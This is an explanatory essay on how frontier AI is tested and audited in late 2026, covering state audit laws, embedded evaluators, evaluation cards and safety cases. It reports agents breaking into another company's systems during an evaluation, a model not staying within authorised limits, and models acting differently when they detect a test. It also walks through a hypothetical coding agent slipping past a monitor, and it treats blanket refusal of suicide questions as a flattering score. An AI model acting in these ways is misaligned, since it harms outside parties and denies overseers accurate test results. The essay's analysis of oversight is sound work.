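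Some harm occurs before a model reaches deployment approval. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final version could not have caught such incidents, which arose much earlier in development. It also argues that many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and controls as on the model. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to place its own evaluators inside AI companies, but the timing of the Hugging Face attack supports it.

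### An argument for approving deployments

Konrad and colleagues argue that approval should apply to a model's deployment in a particular domain. They oppose the demand that people understand a model's internal workings before allowing its use, which they call the open-box fallacy. Their two main arguments are that a model's abilities vary too much between similar tasks for a general approval or ban to fit, and that societies already license surgeons without a theory of how each surgeon's mind works. Societies rely instead on examinations, records of results, liability and the power to withdraw a licence.

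Understanding how a model works does not always make it safer. Konrad and colleagues cite research in one clinical setting where a model's internal patterns registered hazards better than its answers reflected them, by 53 percentage points. Patients would often not have received the information about a hazard even though the model contained it.

They propose six conditions for approval. A hospital that wants a chatbot to answer questions about appointments might have to meet them as follows:

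| Condition | What the hospital would show |
|---|---|
| Domain coverage | Nearly all questions in the logs concern appointments |
| Verifier strength | Staff can check each answer against the booking system |
| Monitoring | The hospital has a statistically sound plan for detecting new errors |
| Accountability | A named person or body answers for the service |
| Contestability | Patients can get reasons and appeal |
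| Revocation | The hospital has decided in advance what would make it withdraw the chatbot |

Each condition scores 1 if the hospital meets and documents it, and 0 if not. The overall result for a deployment *d* is the lowest of the six scores:

VC(*d*) = min(*v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃, *v*₄, *v*₅, *v*₆)

A hospital that meets five of the six conditions has an average score of 0.83 but an overall result of 0, so it gets no approval. It therefore can't make up for a missing appeals process with excellent test results. A result of 1 allows the authority to consider approval but does not guarantee it.

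The rule may be very strict in practice. Konrad and colleagues rate existing rules in medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice as high, medium or low on each condition, and every field has at least one low rating. Medicine is rated low on monitoring because a review found that only 62 of 692 FDA-approved AI devices had documents containing a prospective study of their performance after release. Konrad and colleagues say this deficiency would block approval under their rule. Many of the other 630 devices may work well, so applying the rule immediately could take useful tools away from patients.

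The comparison with surgeons is also weaker than it looks, because a surgeon's bad habit harms only her own patients, while a fault in a widely used model affects every hospital that uses the model. If 500 hospitals each test the same model for their own use, they may all miss a rare fault that one large test would have found.

Konrad and colleagues make whoever deploys a general-purpose AI model responsible for each use, which is their answer to the objection that such models have no domain. This works for a hospital, but users of a public chatbot choose the domain. If a company declares that its chatbot is for writing and general knowledge, and 5 per cent of 100 million daily messages ask for medical advice, domain coverage is 95 per cent and 5 million messages a day fall outside the approved use. The proposal also doesn't cover criminals who download a model to write malicious software,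 because they will not ask for approval.

They also accept that inspecting a model's workings is plausibly the most direct way to detect hidden aims. A hospital cannot do this inspection, but the developer or an auditor with enough access might. Approving deployments is therefore a good way to control ordinary errors by identifiable organisations, but it depends on someone else having checked the model and its developer.

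### The arrangements in December 2026

Illinois has passed the first US law to require third-party audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California adopted two laws on auditors in September. SB 813 lets the state recognise expert auditors (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most powerful models. Six American companies have also signed a White House accord that CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* describes as voluntary and nonbinding. Anthropic has let outside evaluators into the company.

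| Arrangement | Who tests or audits | Access | Who pays | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | All materials reasonably necessary | The developer | The public and the state, with redactions |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | A recognised or registered auditor, if a company hires one | For the company and auditor to agree | The company | The company |
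| EU AI Act | The developer, and the EU's AI Office if it chooses | The AI Office can request access to the model | The developer, for its own tests | The AI Office, on request |
| White House accord | An external auditor | Not settled | Not settled | A committee of the company's board |
| Anthropic's agreement with METR | Six METR researchers | Close to an employee's | Not settled in general for non-profits | The public, with narrow exceptions |

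The Illinois law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as engrossed before final passage, requires them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. An auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law's requirements and assesses its internal controls. The audit therefore concerns procedures and does not have to include testing a model. Each company sets its own danger thresholds and must explain how it does so.

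According to WSGR Data Advisor, the signed act lets auditors see unredacted versions of what the company publishes, subject to security rules. Under the engrossed bill, those rules may require auditors to work on the company's premises and limit their note-taking. The company must publish the report within 30 days. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

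Neither the Illinois developer nor its auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on its findings. But the auditor may still hope that the company will hire it again next year. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports from a panel discussion that Utah lawmakers are considering the same conflict of interest as they decide whether to require audits. At the same discussion, Matt Schruers, the head of a technology industry association, said lawmakers first need to define what an audit would measure. Without a common standard, a company can look for the auditor whose standard is easiest to meet.

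California's SB 813 does not require any company to hire an auditor, but it gives companies some reason to do so. If someone sues a company for harm, an audit that followed a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence, though it does not decide the case. The state has until January 2028 to write its criteria for recognising auditors, which must cover expertise and independence.

From January 2029, AB 1405 will ban unregistered auditors from selling audits of compliance with state law. It also stops auditors from seeking a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would have stopped them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit.

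In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing. Developers still produce most of the evidence, but Article 92 allows the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to evaluate a model directly or appoint independent experts to do so if the developer's information is not enough.

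Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that a bill in the United States Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas, including third-party auditing. One of the bill's sponsors published an outline on 19 November that would instead let stronger state laws stand.

### Evaluators inside the companies

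Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Outsiders can instead examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three levels of access for evaluators. METR is the only evaluator at the highest level, which includes company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot block METR's reports, but may ask it to remove customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can then tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it agrees with the removal. SecureBio, a biosafety group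 at the lowest level, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. If no SecureBio report appears, readers cannot tell whether the review found nothing or Anthropic withheld permission.

Independence is a harder problem for Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm for its evaluation work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic has discussed trials with non-profits that would use their own funds. This would remove the payment from Anthropic but limit the work to what donors will support.

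OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo and METR. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI says the agreements meet its commitments under the White House accord, which Mowshowitz considers plausible because those commitments were less demanding.

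Access also depends on whether staff feel free to talk. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, says OpenAI dismissed three employees in October. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information and disputes that there is a climate of fear. Whoever is right, employees who fear dismissal may tell an evaluator less, and the evaluator would have no way to measure what it had missed.

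### How an accurate result can mislead

Even a careful evaluator's result may reach a minister in a misleading form. For example, a developer can run ten safety tests and publish only the eight that its model passed, and every published figure will be correct. The Illinois bill limits this by requiring large developers to summarise the results of every risk assessment they do under their own framework, but this does not cover tests that the framework does not call for.

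A developer can also choose a flattering measure. In a November paper described by Business Standard, Anthropic points out that a model can score well on refusals by refusing every question about suicide, although a person in distress may need a kind answer and directions to help. The company also recommends failing a model if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point in a conversation. If 1 per cent of replies are inappropriate and each reply is independent, about 18 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰) of 20-reply conversations will contain at least one, and a developer could accurately report either figure.

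If one model gives eight harmful answers to 200 prompts and another gives four, the difference could easily be due to chance, but a summary that leaves out uncertainty may describe the first model as twice as dangerous.

A test result may also belong to a different version of the model. For example, the model Meta entered on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard was not the one it released. Versions are easy to confuse because one report may use the name "gpt-4" and another report may use "gpt-4-0613", which identifies a particular version.

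Readers can mistake "no evidence of danger" for evidence that there is no danger. Suppose an auditor looks for hidden sabotage using a method that would catch only one in 20 models that commit it. If the chance of sabotage was 10 per cent before the audit, it is still about 9.5 per cent after a clean result. The auditor should therefore report how likely the search was to find sabotage if it was there, or say that this likelihood is unknown.

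### Evaluation Cards

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, propose a standard record to accompany each published result. They based its contents on a review of 52 papers about evaluation and on interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff. Their software collects existing benchmark descriptions, records of test runs and information about models, and matches different names for the same thing.

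A card identifies the exact test behind each score. For example, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on MATH, a family of mathematics benchmarks, is its accuracy on the advanced questions in one version, MATH-500. The card also shows whether the report gives the settings needed to repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, whether the developer or an outsider ran the test, and whether other reports of the same result differ. Researchers and policymakers can view the same record in different forms.

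Reuel and colleagues applied the system to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5 per cent of cases, at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 per cent threshold in 51.9 per cent of cases. Different test settings may explain many of those differences, but a buyer who saw only one score would not know that others existed.

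The cards would help most with unclear versions, missing settings and scores that nobody else has checked. They can show that a developer published no result for a benchmark, but not that it ran the test and hid a bad result. Filling them in automatically saves work, though some details that the software marks as missing may be in documents it does not collect. Someone also has to check that the test is relevant to the claim, because even an irrelevant test can have a complete card.

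### Safety cases

A safety case makes that match explicit. It states a claim about a system's safety, gives the evidence, and sets out the argument that connects them. Suppose a company wants a coding agent to carry out a million tasks on its internal systems over six months:

1. **Claim:** The agent will not seriously damage any outside system during this work.
2. **Argument:** The agent rarely tries to reach outside systems without permission, a monitor stops nearly all attempts, and the agent has no passwords that would let it do serious damage.
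3. **Evidence:** Records show one attempt per 10,000 tasks. In a trial, the monitor stopped 95 of 100 staged attempts. An inspection found no outside passwords within the agent's reach.

On these figures, the agent will make about 100 attempts and about five will get past the monitor. The company is relying on the missing passwords to make those five harmless.

A reviewer then looks for defeaters, reasons the claim might be false or the evidence might not support it. For example, the staged attempts may have been clumsier than real ones. If the monitor stops only half of real attempts, about 50 will get through. The records may also leave out attempts that nobody noticed, and an agent that can get past a monitor may also be able to steal a password. The company can answer a defeater with new evidence, add a safeguard or make a narrower claim. If it cannot answer one, it should leave the doubt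 in the document for the decision-maker to see.

An argument set out in steps is more useful than a list of scores because a reader can see which step is weakest. For example, the three kinds of evidence that OpenAI combines and Apollo's findings on the four claims it is examining at the company could support different steps of one argument.

A safety case can also become a defense of a decision that people have already made. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway, and that the safety case had missed serious dangers. The search for defeaters is meant to prevent this, but it works only if reviewers are able and willing to find them.

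In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before continuing frontier training runs, which produce the most advanced models. This would move the check earlier, to the period when Apollo says some of the worst risks arise. It would also make safety harder to argue, because developers would have to use evidence from the latest saved version to support a claim about a model that further training will change. During one stage of its training, for example, OpenAI's o3 model became about ten times as likely to mention that it was in an alignment test. Developers would therefore have to say how far training could go before they needed new evidence. If they also judged their own cases, the requirement would resemble the self-declaration behind most CE marks.

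### False assurance and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Some critics think current audits reassure people more than they should. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI company, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents and would leave some things unreviewed. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, but Krell notes that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. He still prefers the arrangement to nothing and says people should treat its findings as those of a pilot.

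Others point to what tests already achieve. In late September 2026, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. No law required those tests, and OpenAI could have kept the result private.

The two views are compatible because a weak test, like the lenient one in the earlier regulator example, can justify delaying a model that fails it without justifying approval of one that passes.

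The GPT-6.1 decision shows that an unfavourable result can stop a release, at least when the company's managers take it seriously. It provides little information about the models that passed. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the result was a false alarm. The model may have failed mainly in artificial situations, like the models in Hsu and Arnesen's study, which ignored warnings more often in the test than in real use. An independent evaluator would need the test records and a sample of the model's ordinary work to find out.

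OpenAI signed the White House accord the day after the report and reached its agreements with the four assessors seven weeks later. It also moved on to a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. This model shows signs of evaluation awareness, which will make any improvement in its test results harder for the assessors to interpret.
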